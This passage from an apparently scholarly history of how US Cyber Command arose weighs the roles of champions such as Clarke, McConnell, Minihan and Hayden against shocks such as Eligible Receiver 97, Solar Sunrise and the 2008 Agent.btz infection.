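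This suggests that a champion without command or budget authority can put a subject on the agenda and get agencies to write plans. It is much less clear that such a person can make agencies follow those plans when doing so requires them to spend money or give up independence. Clarke's case is an imperfect test because until late 2001 he was also responsible for counterterrorism, which took up much of his time. He might have achieved more with a single job, but Hamre's program had no such distraction and ran into much the same problem.

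Clarke was unhappy with the result. When Cyber Command was about to open in 2010, he pointed out in an interview with Michigan Public (2010) that it would defend the military while pipelines, railroads and banks had to look after themselves. He had spent years trying to protect those civilian networks, but the institution with the people and the money defended the Pentagon.

### The post after Clarke

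Obama promised during his 2008 campaign to appoint a cybersecurity chief who would report directly to him. In May 2009 he announced a weaker position, whose holder would have "regular access" to the president but report to both the national security adviser and the head of the National Economic Council, Larry Summers. According to Washingtonian, Summers had pressed for the split, and people close to the discussions thought he wanted control over any new regulations. Clarke had also had two bosses, but both worked on security, whereas the new coordinator would answer partly to someone whose job was to protect economic growth. Obama did not fill the post until December, when he appointed Schmidt.

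The job remained a creation of the president, and the White House abolished it in May 2018, the same month Cyber Command became a full combatant command.

Congress responded by putting a similar job into law in January 2021. The National Cyber Director needs Senate confirmation and leads an office within the White House. The Senate confirmed the third permanent director, Sean Cairncross, in August 2025. Congress can now question the director and controls the office's funding, which partly addresses the concern that had kept Clarke's post weak. The director reviews agencies' budget proposals and advises on whether they fit national cyber policy, but OMB still assembles the president's budget and the agencies still run their own networks. A president who loses interest can still ignore the director's advice, but would need Congress to abolish the post.

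## McConnell, Minihan and Hayden: making network warfare an NSA mission

Like Clarke, NSA's directors in the 1990s could not give orders to military commanders, but they ran a large agency whose staff knew how to break into computers. Three directors in a row, Mike McConnell, Kenneth Minihan and Michael Hayden, tried to turn that skill into a military mission. When McConnell arrived in 1992, NSA had no formal authority to develop ways to attack networks. By the time Hayden left in 2005, its director also commanded the military's network attack organization.

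### McConnell's information warfare unit

McConnell was a Navy vice admiral who had served as intelligence chief to General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, during the Gulf War. Powell put him in charge of the daily press briefings on the war.

McConnell wanted NSA to operate inside computer networks as well as listen to phone calls and radio signals. One inspiration was the 1992 film *Sneakers*, in which a character describes a war over who controls information. According to The Governance Post's review of Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, the line prompted McConnell to speed up the agency's move into the digital age. He set up an information warfare unit whose work, according to Washingtonian, went beyond spying. Its staff would get into an enemy's systems, scramble communications and plant false messages so that the enemy stopped trusting its own information.

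Some of the resistance came from inside NSA. The agency had to protect American systems as well as penetrate foreign ones, and both often ran the same commercial software. A passage from Kaplan's book in Goodreads' *Dark Territory Quotes* describes NSA's managers as reluctant to patch security holes. McConnell was also among the experts who warned the Clinton administration about the risks of an interconnected world, but Washingtonian reports that Clinton was reluctant to do anything that might hold back business on the growing internet.

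The law was another obstacle, because it separates intelligence work from military operations in the United States, and damaging an enemy's network looks more like a military operation. *Thinking Out Loud About Cyberspace* (Black, 1997), an article in NSA's internal journal, reports that the secretary of defense formally gave the agency authority to develop techniques for computer network attack on 3 March 1997. The Washington Times (2013) names the secretary as William Cohen. McConnell had left NSA about a year earlier, so he had built the unit before the agency had this authority.

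Black, the NSA director's special assistant for information warfare, argued that attack was the "natural companion" of the agency's work exploiting foreign networks and protecting American ones. Cohen gave NSA the attack mission three months before the exercise that frightened the Pentagon and eleven months before the intrusion that followed it, so neither event can have caused his decision. That timing favors the champion account over the shock account on this point. It is less clear which champion deserves the credit, since McConnell had built the unit, Minihan was director when NSA received the authority, and Black was working on the subject full time.

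### Minihan's earlier attempts

Minihan, an Air Force general, took over from McConnell in February 1996. He had already spent several years arguing that computers mattered in war. In 1994, while he commanded the Air Intelligence Agency in San Antonio, Texas, the Air Force was preparing for a possible invasion of Haiti. A junior officer who had once manipulated the phone system to make free calls worked out how to tie up every phone line in Haiti. The country's air defenses relied on those lines, so American aircraft could have flown in undetected. Haiti's military rulers agreed to step down before the invasion, so nobody tried the plan, but it impressed Minihan.

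Minihan had less success with his colleagues in his next two posts, as the Air Force's intelligence chief and then as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency.

His clearest success was in his own service, the Air Force. He and Colonel Walter Rhoads, a pilot who ran an information warfare branch, pressed for a combat unit for information warfare. In August 1995 the Air Force ordered the creation of the 609th Information Warfare Squadron, with Rhoads in command. In the Atlantic Council's *Lessons From Our Cyber Past* (2012), a transcript of a discussion among the first cyber commanders, Rhoads recalled that hardly anyone understood the mission. The offensive half was so secret that officers could discuss it only in secure rooms. In one exercise his attackers had two hours on their own side's networks, and in that time they took control of the air tasking order, the document that assigns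 aircraft to missions.

Despite that result, Air Force leaders decided in June 1998 to close the squadron to save money and staff, and moved most of its work back to the Air Intelligence Agency. Minihan had left the Air Force staff by then, so the closure fits the prediction that a young organization will stall when its champion leaves. But the Air Force might have closed the squadron anyway to save money.

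Written warnings hadn't worked much better. Warner describes a 1995 tabletop exercise at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that simulated an attack on American infrastructure. RAND concluded that the US homeland might no longer be a sanctuary. In 1996, a Pentagon advisory board warned that connecting military systems to networks outside the department's control had created a "tunnel of vulnerability." Neither warning led to a joint organization for defending networks.

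### Eligible Receiver 97

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs regularly ran surprise exercises, called Eligible Receiver, to test how the Pentagon responded to a crisis. As director of NSA, Minihan could go beyond warnings, and he proposed that the 1997 exercise include a break-in to the Defense Department's own computers, which no earlier exercise had involved.

NSA's red team had about 25 people. Campbell, who later commanded the first task force, told the Atlantic Council that the team spent about six months scouting the Defense Department's networks, under rules meant to stop them from using inside knowledge. Whenever they got into a system, they left a small file to prove it. Campbell remembered John Hamre giving permission for this as deputy secretary of defense, but Hamre did not take that post until the month after the exercise, so someone else presumably gave it.

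Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, reconstructs the exercise's elaborate scenario from declassified documents. The red team played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make the United States change its policies toward those countries. People playing North Korean commandos hijacked a ship at sea, and the script also included attacks on satellite tracking stations in Guam and Hawaii, with four civilian hostages. The organizers produced a daily news broadcast about the fictional crisis.

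The exercise involved much of the government. In a memo sent the day after it began, the Joint Staff (1997) asked a dozen departments and agencies, including the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Transportation, to name someone its crisis team could reach at any hour.

The red team attacked real military systems but only simulated strikes on civilian power and telephone systems. The planners based those strikes on weaknesses they had assessed in real systems. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of declassified slides, the red team used only commonly available hacking tools. It planned to change and remove data, block access to computers and disrupt e-mail and phone service, among other things. It got into systems at Pacific Command, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and several other headquarters.

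Much of this required no great technical skill. Some staff gave out passwords over the phone, and others threw them in the trash, where the attackers could find them. Kaplan writes, in another passage quoted by Goodreads, that the red team had particular trouble with the server of the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate. So one member called the office, pretended to be from the Pentagon's computer support staff, and asked about resetting passwords. The person who answered told him the existing password.

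The Joint Staff had scheduled two weeks for the exercise, with another two in reserve, but it was over in four days. Campbell remembered it lasting about ten days, but the Joint Chiefs' slides date it to 9–13 June. Keith Abernethy, who chose the red team's targets, said the defenders were on the run by the third day and his side had done only about 30 percent of what it could have.

The defenders had problems besides weak passwords. Abernethy found that their intrusion detection systems worked fairly well, but reports of break-ins arrived two weeks late. The Joint Chiefs' slides list several other failures, including that the department had no structure or process for coordinating its defense. A Marine general who took part said officials could not easily tell a crime from a military attack, so they did not know whether the FBI or the Pentagon should respond.

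The exercise succeeded where the written warnings had failed, probably because the evidence came from the audience's own computers. An officer could dispute RAND's assumptions much more easily than a file that a stranger had left on the command's server. The exercise provided much weaker evidence about the civilian power grid, since that attack was simulated, and none about whether North Korea or Iran could or would do the same. Minihan's agency had also proposed the attack and carried it out, so skeptics had reason to wonder whether the test was typical.

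### Finding someone to take charge

Martelle writes that the exercise "led directly" to the organization that became Cyber Command. That is broadly right, but creating the organization also took eighteen months, a real intrusion and much work by people other than Minihan.

Campbell, then a brigadier general, arrived at the Pentagon that summer to run the Joint Staff's new division for information operations. His group turned the observations from the exercise into recommendations and took them to General Peter Pace, the Joint Staff's director of operations. The recommendations were addressed to organizations across the department, and it soon became clear that none of them could take responsibility for all the repairs. Pace ended the meeting early and told the group to work out who should lead.

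In November, senior officers from the services were still considering several options, including enlarging a small response cell on the Joint Staff or giving the job to an existing command, to DISA or to NSA. The services' resistance to outside control ruled out NSA despite its success in June.

On 3 February 1998, Air Force staff in San Antonio noticed an intruder in the computers of Andrews Air Force Base, just outside Washington. Investigators found similar break-ins across the department and named the case Solar Sunrise, after Solaris, the operating system on the affected computers. According to the Joint Chiefs' slides, the intruders followed the same steps at site after site. They looked for a server with a well-known flaw, used the flaw to get in, planted a program that gathered data, and returned to collect the data. They got many passwords this way.

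The intrusions were alarming because the United States was preparing for possible military operations in the Persian Gulf, and some of the traffic seemed to come from the United Arab Emirates. The networks were unclassified, but the military used them for transport, pay and medical records. The slides rank ordinary hackers as the most likely culprits and a coordinated strategic attack as the worst case. Investigators couldn't tell which it was because the intruders had hidden their origin by passing through several other computers.

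The hackers were teenagers. On 26 February the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California, and on 18 March Israeli police arrested an 18-year-old who had been helping them. One of the boys said they "did it for the power." The teenagers had done no known damage.

The Joint Chiefs' slides describe Solar Sunrise as having "confirmed" the exercise's findings, and Campbell described its effect similarly. It also persuaded some people whom the exercise had not. The Army, for example, discovered that it had no effective way to watch its own networks for intruders. But the Joint Staff had already spent months looking for someone to put in charge before the break-in at Andrews, so the intrusion probably only sped up that decision.

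At some point in these months Hamre gathered about 30 people in the secretary of defense's conference room and asked who was in charge. Campbell got the job of finding an answer. He could not remember later whether he had raised his hand or someone had poked him and he had jumped. James David Bryan, an Army general who was also in the room and later succeeded Campbell, thought somebody had kicked Campbell's chair. Historians usually place this meeting soon after the discovery of Solar Sunrise, but in 2012 Campbell described it as part of the follow-up to Eligible Receiver. The date affects whether the exercise or the intrusion deserves more credit for Hamre's question.

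He and his colleagues decided on a new task force and then had to persuade the services to accept it. By May 1998 the two candidate locations were San Antonio, where the Joint Command and Control Warfare Center already worked on related problems, and DISA's offices near Washington. According to the National Security Archive, the services' operations deputies recommended San Antonio, but the Joint Chiefs chose DISA. Its director, Lieutenant General David Kelley, had offered the use of his monitoring center, and JTF-GNO's history adds that the site was close to senior leaders and to agencies such as NSA.

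Campbell said that Hamre and Admiral Dennis Blair, the director of the Joint Staff, deserved much of the credit for overcoming the services' opposition, and that the task force probably would not have survived without their protection. His own group helped by designing the task force to follow joint doctrine closely, so that opponents could not object on doctrinal grounds.

The services still won important concessions. Campbell wanted operational control over the units that would carry out his instructions, which would have let him organize and employ them as he saw fit. He got tactical control, a narrower power to direct them in particular tasks, and had to rely partly on their consent. The services also would not let the task force do much to prevent break-ins. In October 1998 Captain Jay Healey, an Air Force intelligence officer, wrote that they had "strongly resisted" giving it that role.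 Yet the exercise had shown that careless handling of passwords was a large part of the problem, and an Air Force analysis the following year found that only 13 percent of the most serious intrusions definitely could not have been prevented.

When Bryan took command of the task force in June 2000, he expected more than the 30 or so people he found lined up in a parking lot. He asked to meet his subordinate commanders and learned that he had none. The officers who ran the services' networks met with him anyway. He had no formal authority over them, but they agreed to follow his directives in emergencies, an arrangement he called the "great get-along."

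Minihan got the Pentagon to recognize a problem he had been describing for years, but the Joint Chiefs then gave the job of solving it to a different agency. Like Clarke, he could put a problem on the agenda but had little control over what happened next. His record also somewhat supports the view that the office matters more than the person. He had the same convictions at the Defense Intelligence Agency, but at NSA he had a red team, and he managed to get it into an exercise that senior officers couldn't ignore.

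### Hayden and the command at Fort Meade

Hayden became director in March 1999, three months after the task force began work. He had led the Air Intelligence Agency in the mid-1990s, as Minihan had before him. In *The making of America's cyberweapons*, adapted from his 2016 memoir and published in The Christian Science Monitor, Hayden writes that he and his colleagues in Texas had come to see cyberspace as a place where wars would happen, like land, sea, air and space. When the deputy secretary of defense described it that way in 2010, Hayden thought the deputy secretary might have been copying from their notes.

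Hayden wanted NSA to have the organizations to act on this idea, and by early 2005 it had three: the NSA Threat Operations Center for defense, Tailored Access Operations for breaking into foreign networks to spy, and JFCC-NW for attack. Hayden took command of JFCC-NW that January but had little time to shape it, because the president announced his nomination to a new intelligence post a month later and the Senate confirmed him in April.

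Explaining how the director of NSA came to hold the attack mission, Hayden writes that the Joint Chiefs gave the arrangement a vote of confidence and that Congress "swallowed some unusual command relationships." He says that he "probably pushed some of it along," but Cartwright or Rumsfeld made the formal decision.

The change also had practical reasons that had little to do with Hayden. Bryan's task force had taken on the attack mission in 2001, after the head of Space Command asked him to do so over lunch in Colorado. Bryan told the Atlantic Council that by about 2003 attack made up 30 percent of his mission but took 70 percent of his time, because the work was so secret. He also thought that failure in defense was much more dangerous for the country than failure in attack. His task force already depended on NSA for help. And because Ellis had put the attack staff at Fort Meade, Cartwright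 only had to place it under NSA's director, who was based there too.

Hayden's main contribution was probably to make NSA the obvious place to put network attack, by building up people and techniques that the military commands lacked. He was partly building on his predecessors' work. He describes the three organizations as the product of about a decade, and McConnell and Minihan had run NSA for much of it. We have much less evidence that he campaigned for the command or persuaded Cartwright to give it to him.

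He admits that in 2004 and 2005 American operators were mostly "spray painting virtual graffiti on digital subway cars." Before the invasion of Iraq, they e-mailed Iraqi officials to warn them about it, which did little more than annoy them. During the Balkan wars, they made the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević's phone ring constantly, with no sign that it shortened the conflict. The attack organization had a commander and a place in the Pentagon's structure well before it had many useful weapons.

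Part of the difficulty was technical, because operators could spend months or years getting into a target and then lose access when its owner installed a routine upgrade. Hayden also blames secrecy and the approval process. White House officials asked reasonable questions about side effects, such as how many hospitals might lose power if the military shut down the electricity at one base. The answers were seldom ready, and the officials would postpone the decision to another meeting. Hayden recalls that participants left one approval session with different ideas of what they had authorized.

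Hayden's view of these operations changed after he moved to the CIA. While he was director there, the government approved a plan to delay an Osama bin Laden video by taking down websites that al-Qaeda might use. One of the sites belonged to a Middle Eastern government that was helping the United States against terrorism. The attack worked, but it kept going after the partner had noticed. Cartwright, by then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed that Hayden could promise it would stop within 24 hours. It didn't stop, for reasons Hayden says he still cannot explain. He told the national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, that the CIA would oppose future operations until the government had a better way of managing them.

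This came from the first commander of JFCC-NW, who writes that the CIA had no objection to network attack in principle and had its own unit for it. But at the CIA he was responsible for the relationship that the attack had damaged, and officials' enthusiasm for a capability they champion may depend on whether its use harms their own office's work.

Hayden distrusted Keith Alexander, the general who succeeded him at NSA. Alexander had led the Army's intelligence command from 2001 to 2003, while Hayden ran NSA, and had encouraged the growth of the Army's own network warfare unit. He later campaigned for a full cyber command. Kaplan describes the distrust, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that it was mutual. Hayden's memoir is polite but cool about Alexander. It credits him with aggressively promoting the mission and adds that Alexander may at times have gotten ahead of the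 Obama administration.

The feud seems to have had little effect on the institution. Cartwright had attached the attack command to the office of NSA director, so it passed to a successor whom Hayden might not have chosen. A champion who wants a reform to last would do well to attach the new authority to an office in the same way, even though a rival may benefit.

### McConnell and two presidents

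McConnell returned to government in February 2007 as Director of National Intelligence, a post that gave him regular access to the president. He had spent the intervening years at Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor with a commercial interest in the subject, where he worked with officials from the New York Stock Exchange on a report about how hackers could alter the accounts of major banks.

Washingtonian reports that in 2007 McConnell asked for an hour with President Bush and his senior advisers to propose an operation in Iraq. Insurgents were coordinating roadside bomb attacks by cell phone, and he wanted to get inside their communications. Bush approved within 15 minutes. American forces then sent false messages that led insurgents into ambushes, and some administration officials later gave this kind of intelligence more credit than the extra troops for turning the war around. Those officials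 had an interest in the operation's success, and its effects are hard to separate from everything else that changed in Iraq that year.

McConnell had 45 minutes left, so he told Bush that America's own banks, phone systems and power grids were open to the same methods. Bush pointed to the secure phone on his desk and asked whether someone could break into it. McConnell answered that if a device could be exploited, they had to assume that enemies either already had the means to do it or were developing them. He added that if the September 11 hijackers had instead carried out a successful cyberattack on a single American bank, the economic damage would have been ten times greater.

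Bush asked Henry Paulson, the treasury secretary and former head of Goldman Sachs, whether this was true. Paulson said it was, and that his worst fear at Goldman had been a hacker tampering with a large bank's data. Bush gave McConnell 30 days to produce a plan.

Paulson's answer mattered because he had worked in banking and had no stake in NSA's budget. His fear was evidence that bankers took the danger seriously, but it did little to support McConnell's figure. McConnell's comparison assumed that the attack would succeed, the hardest part to establish. As far as the account shows, nobody in the room asked how likely that was, or whether a bank could restore its records from backups.

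The order of McConnell's presentation also helped. He had just convinced Bush that American operators could take over an enemy's network, and Bush had approved the operation. It would have been awkward for Bush to doubt a few minutes later that a capable enemy could do something similar to the United States.

The plan became the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative of 2008. The government would cut the thousands of connections between its systems and the public internet to fewer than a hundred, and NSA would watch military and intelligence networks for intruders. The president's attention made the agencies negotiate, but they fought over turf and took months to agree, despite the 30-day deadline.

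McConnell tried to make sure that the next president would care about cybersecurity too. After Barack Obama secured the Democratic nomination in 2008, McConnell gave him his first secret national security briefing, which was mostly about terrorism. Near the end, Obama asked what else he should be watching. McConnell said cybersecurity, and told him that the Bush administration's work was only a first step.

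Obama did take up the subject, but the briefing may not have been the main reason. Intruders who investigators suspected were working from China had spent about two months inside his campaign's computers, reading its policy papers and travel plans. Obama spoke about the intrusion when he announced his cybersecurity strategy in May 2009. The briefing from a champion and the small shock of the intrusion came within the same few months, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

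### Exercises and access

Minihan and McConnell persuaded people in very different ways. Minihan's exercise produced facts that many people could examine, including a list of failures and the names of the systems involved. It could convince officers who distrusted NSA, because they didn't have to take its director's word. McConnell's meeting with Bush depended on a few people trusting him and one another, but it was much quicker because Bush could give an order on the spot.

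Access to the president has often been less effective than that meeting suggests. In 1984 John Poindexter, Ronald Reagan's deputy national security adviser, drafted a directive on protecting the country's computer networks, and Reagan signed it. Poindexter had at least as much access as McConnell did later. But the directive let a committee led by a Pentagon official identify "sensitive" information held outside the government, and privacy advocates feared that officials would supervise private networks. Congress's auditors found the term so vague that officials might use it to conceal harmless facts. Poindexter had not won over the people the policy would affect, and the plan went largely unused for years.

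An exercise can also fail to bring about change. Rhoads's squadron captured its own side's air tasking order in one, and the Air Force still closed the squadron. Eligible Receiver had a wider effect, partly because its victims included the Pentagon's own command center and several combatant commands, and partly because Campbell's division had to turn the results into recommendations. Those recommendations stalled, then were revived when California teenagers carried out a real intrusion that February. If the teenagers had chosen other targets, the task force might have been created later or with even less authority.

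McConnell warned the Clinton administration in the 1990s with little effect, then warned Bush in 2007 and got a plan. Better access may explain the difference, but so may other changes. By 2007 the United States had lived through September 11, hackers had disrupted much of Estonia's internet that spring, and NSA had far more results to point to than when McConnell ran it. These changes make his later success weaker evidence for the power of access.

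The two methods also gave Minihan and McConnell different amounts of control. Minihan needed the Joint Chiefs to run his exercise, and once the results were in, the services could argue over the remedy. The services kept NSA out of command and limited what the new task force could do. McConnell made his case in private and then received the job of writing the plan, which put his old agency in charge of watching the military's networks.

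## The case that shocks drive reorganization

Champions had been warning the Pentagon about its networks since the early 1990s, but for years little changed. People who credit shocks think officials resist warnings because acting on them means giving up money or independence to prevent something that hasn't happened yet. In their view, a serious intrusion makes resistance harder because those officials then have to explain why they weren't ready.

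### How a shock changes an organization

The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea of a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected American policy. He defines it as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time.

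The last condition matters because it gives officials little chance to settle among themselves what the event means. Groups that already wanted a new policy can use the event to recruit supporters and challenge defenders of the old one. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, for example, ended years of deadlock in Congress over who should pay for such accidents, and a new law passed the following year. Birkland also found that similar disasters can have very different effects on policy, partly because an organized group is ready to press for change after only some of them.

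In peacetime a military rarely finds out whether its methods work, so officers can defend them for decades. *Cultural Change in Military Organizations* describes a school of thought in which military culture changes only after an outside shock, such as the defeats of Germany and Japan in the Second World War. On this view, a defeat creates what the scholar Jeffrey Lantis calls a "cultural dilemma," in which old beliefs no longer explain events. People respond by recombining old practices or inventing new ones.

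An intrusion into a computer network could work the same way on a smaller scale. It discredits routines, because the approved procedures did not keep the intruder out. It brings the problem to the attention of leaders who normally leave networks to technicians. It also weakens opponents of reorganization, since a service that failed to protect its networks has a harder time arguing that it should keep running them.

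### Operation Buckshot Yankee

The best evidence for this account comes from a malware infection in 2008. The malware had circulated on the internet for months without causing alarm, according to *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), a Washington Post article based on interviews with two dozen current and former officials and others who knew of the operation. In June it turned up on the military computers of a NATO government. Mikko Hypponen, a researcher at the Finnish security company F-Secure, named it Agent.btz. It copied itself from an infected computer onto any thumb drive plugged into it, and from the drive onto the next computer.

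In October, NSA analysts found it on the network that the Defense and State Departments use for classified material, including battle plans for Iraq and Afghanistan. It had also reached the network that carries top-secret intelligence. The military normally keeps such networks physically separate from the public internet.

A young analyst noticed the program was "beaconing," or signaling a master computer for instructions. The analyst belonged to a team NSA had assembled in 2006 to hunt for suspicious activity on the government's secure networks. After a few days the team decided the breach was serious. On the afternoon of Friday, 24 October, an aide passed a note to Richard Schaeffer, NSA's top official for protecting computer systems, who was in a briefing with President Bush at the agency. At 4:30 Schaeffer went to Keith Alexander's office and told him they had a problem. That evening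 NSA briefed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the deputy secretary of defense and senior members of Congress.

The team worked through the night on a way to exploit the beaconing. Since the program was requesting instructions, they could reply with an order to shut down. They first had to make sure this would not disrupt software that commanders were using in two wars, so on Saturday they loaded a server onto a truck and drove it to a nearby DISA office for a test. They switched on their fix at 2:30 that afternoon, 22 hours after Schaeffer's visit to Alexander, and the program on the test server soon went dormant.

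Removing it everywhere else took much longer. Staff had to take infected computers offline, clean them and reformat their hard drives. JTF-GNO did most of this work, under the name Operation Buckshot Yankee. NSA's Tailored Access Operations searched outside the military's networks for new variants so that defenders could prepare for them. JFCC-NW proposed ways to disable the malware on other people's computers, including some in foreign countries. Senior officials rejected the proposals because they considered Agent.btz espionage rather than an attack.

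In November the Pentagon banned thumb drives worldwide. Many officers in the field objected because they used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked* reported that many officers in the war zones wore the drives on lanyards around their necks. It also reported that Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had briefed Gates on the infection and had taken the exceptional step of briefing Bush.

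New infections tapered off in early 2009, but the full cleanup took nearly 14 months, according to *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010). The ban lasted until February 2010. The cleanup was difficult partly because the Pentagon didn't know what computers it had. General Kevin Chilton, the head of Strategic Command, asked how many were on the network and how staff had configured them, and still had no answer after more than a month.

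### Why Lynn called it a turning point

The public knew few details of the infection until William Lynn, the deputy secretary of defense, described it in *Defending a New Domain*, an article in *Foreign Affairs* (Lynn 2010). He called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever, a "wake-up call" and a "turning point" in cyber defense strategy. In a later talk, Lynn said that before the infection, officials had not thought anyone could penetrate the classified networks. He also said the repair had taken a lot of time, energy and money, but gave no figure.

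Lynn argued that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace because skilled programmers will always find some weakness. The military therefore could not rely only on firewalls at the edge of its networks. It also had to hunt for intruders inside them and use intelligence about foreign hackers to anticipate new attacks. But a "loose confederation" of task forces in different places had been running the defense. Lynn wrote that linking the defenders to NSA's intelligence was one of the most important reasons for creating Cyber Command. The response to Agent.btz was a good example of this link, since NSA had found the program and tracked its variants while JTF-GNO cleaned the machines.

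Alexander drew the connection more directly. According to The Washington Times (2010), he said in a June 2010 speech that the Pentagon had combined its two cyber units under NSA because of the intrusion. He later told Nakashima that the intrusion had been "a great catalyst."

Some people who worked on the cleanup doubted parts of Lynn's account. He wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a drive, which someone then inserted into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. But investigators collected thousands of drives and never identified the first infected one. Nakashima describes another likely scenario, in which someone in Afghanistan used a drive at an internet cafe and then in a classified computer. Officials suspected Russia's intelligence service almost from the start, and Russia denied it. Some former officials thought Russian criminals might have written the program,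 or that someone else might have adapted Russian code.

The program may also have stolen nothing, since officials said they found no evidence that it had ever reached a master computer or delivered any secrets. It was a variant of a worm that the security company Symantec had rated "very low" risk in 2007. When Shachtman asked why a spy agency would launch such a feeble attack, Lynn agreed that it wasn't the most capable threat but thought this helped his case, because even a weak program had compromised the military's networks. That is a good argument for better defenses but a less persuasive one for a new command, because administrators could have contained the worm by turning off the Windows feature that automatically runs programs on newly connected drives.

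### What the infection changed

Shachtman reports that the Pentagon's leaders were considering a merger of attack and defense before November 2008, and that the infection "turbo-charged" the process. Warner likewise writes that the command's parts came together "more by design than by fortuitous chance." The infection was therefore not the source of the idea, though it could explain why Gates acted on it within eight months.

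The intrusion probably also affected who would be in charge. JTF-GNO was responsible for defending the networks, but NSA found the intruder and had a working fix a day after alerting senior officials. In 1998 the services' opposition had ruled out NSA to lead network defense. Ten years later Alexander could argue from recent experience that defenders needed his agency's foreign intelligence, and it was hard to claim that the existing arrangement worked well. If DISA's staff had noticed the beacon first, the case for putting NSA's director in command would have been weaker.

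Commanders began to pay attention too. Chilton said that a year earlier they had left cyberspace to "the sys-admin guy." The Pentagon sped up the rollout of a new system for detecting threats on individual computers and made security training and software updates mandatory.

Opponents outside the Pentagon gave up much less. In the summer of 2009, defense officials began drafting an order that would have let Strategic Command and Cyber Command respond to attacks on critical private networks in the United States as well as military ones. The Justice Department feared a precedent for military action on domestic networks, and the CIA did not want the military operating on its foreign turf. The State Department worried that the military would disrupt a server in a friendly country, and the Department of Homeland Security wanted to keep its own lead role. Even Cartwright, then vice chairman of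 the Joint Chiefs, thought the two commands "were asking for way too much authority." The order that officials signed in February 2011 let the military defend only its own networks unless the president gave special permission. The infection had exposed a failure on military networks, so it did little to help the Pentagon argue for authority over civilian ones.

It did not end the military's bad habits either. The new defenses failed to stop an Army intelligence analyst from copying a huge number of classified documents and giving them to WikiLeaks. In 2015 defense leaders traced about 80 percent of incidents to careless users, poor management or badly built networks. They launched a program of 11 tasks to fix these problems, with deadlines in 2016. In 2020 GAO found that seven were unfinished.

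### Moonlight Maze and Estonia

Other alarming intrusions had weaker or slower effects. In 1998 investigators discovered that hackers had been taking sensitive but unclassified material from the Pentagon, other federal agencies and universities. They named the case Moonlight Maze and traced it to Russia. A foreign government was a more worrying suspect than the teenagers behind Solar Sunrise, but Moonlight Maze did not lead to a new task force. The Pentagon was already planning its first one because of Solar Sunrise and Eligible Receiver.

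One reason may be that officials saw Moonlight Maze as spying. RAND includes it among its cases of cyber espionage and lists possible responses such as sanctions, expelling diplomats and counterintelligence. Governments can do all of these without reorganizing their armed forces. The theft was also slow and secret, so it lacked the suddenness of Birkland's focusing events.

In the spring of 2007, during a dispute with Russia over a Soviet war memorial, attackers overwhelmed the websites of Estonia's government, banks and news media. Larry Pfeiffer, who spent two decades at NSA, told the Washington radio station WTOP that the episode showed "an entire nation could be disrupted." WTOP reports that he considered it one of the defining catalysts for Cyber Command. The station published the interview in 2026, in a series made in partnership with the defense contractor HII.

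The attack on Estonia is unlikely to have been a direct cause of Cyber Command. Gates ordered the command's creation two years later and assigned it to defend military networks, whereas the attackers in Estonia had mostly hit civilian ones. The attack was probably more useful to people such as McConnell, who were already worried about American banks and power grids.

A shock in another field can set back a cyber reform. In November 2006, before the attack on Estonia, the Air Force announced plans for a major cyberspace command under one of its existing headquarters, the 8th Air Force. In August 2007, a bomber crew flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing they were on board. The Air Force then had the 8th concentrate entirely on nuclear operations, which left the planned command without a headquarters. In 2009 it set up a lower-ranking cyber organization under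 Space Command instead.

### Who turns an intrusion into a shock?

Rebecca Slayton found that Pentagon insiders had been invoking "wake-up calls" since the 1990s to get more effort devoted to network operations, and Lynn's was the latest in the series. On 25 August 2010 the department's news service summarized his article in *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010). The summary repeated the phrase "wake-up call" and mentioned none of the doubts that Shachtman reported the same day.

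This makes shocks hard to separate from champions. The story could still be true, since the insiders may have wanted more effort because they had seen the intrusions. But somebody has to detect an intruder, work out what happened and convince a senior official that it matters. NSA noticed Agent.btz because it had set up a team to look for such intrusions a year after Alexander became director. NSA also gained the most from the response.

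Statistics about intrusions have a similar problem. In the 1990s, computer emergency response teams argued for more resources by showing policymakers that the number of incidents was rising exponentially. But the number of computers on the internet was too, and more people were looking for break-ins. Some of the increase probably reflected these changes rather than a greater danger to each machine.

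Secrecy gives insiders more control over how an intrusion is interpreted. Newspapers reported the infection in November 2008, but officials withheld most of the details, and Lynn's article appeared after Cyber Command had opened. Public pressure therefore can't explain much of Gates's decision, so Agent.btz fits the theory about militaries and surprise better than it fits Birkland's.

The Internet worm of November 1988 is probably the clearest early example of a shock leading quickly to a new institution. This self-copying program disrupted much of the early internet, which was then mainly a research network sponsored by the Defense Department. Victims could see without an expert's help that their computers had stopped working properly. By January 1989 a new federally funded center at Carnegie Mellon University was coordinating responses to such emergencies. However, creating the center did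 not require taking authority away from the armed services.

### Countries without a known shock

In *Cultural Change in Military Organizations*, Erica Lonergan and Jack Snyder doubt that shocks explain much in this field. They argue that because no "cyber Pearl Harbor" has occurred, change is more likely to come from competition among groups inside the military. In their view, neither the attack on Estonia nor Titan Rain, a Chinese espionage campaign against the Pentagon in 2005, was a major shock.

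This argument works well for the Army's cyber branch, but less well for Cyber Command. It may take a catastrophic defeat to change what soldiers think a warrior is. Merging two headquarters is a much smaller step, and a few frightening weeks might be enough to bring it about.

Other countries provide another test. If a military needs a shock before it will build a cyber organization, countries that have not had a shock should not have cyber commands. *The Diffusion of Cyber Forces* (Blessing 2020) presents the first comprehensive dataset on cyber forces, covering 2000 to 2018. It includes only active-duty military organizations with the authority and ability to direct network operations for strategic ends. Examples of new commands include South Korea's in 2010, Colombia's in 2011, and those of Britain, Turkey and Spain in 2013.

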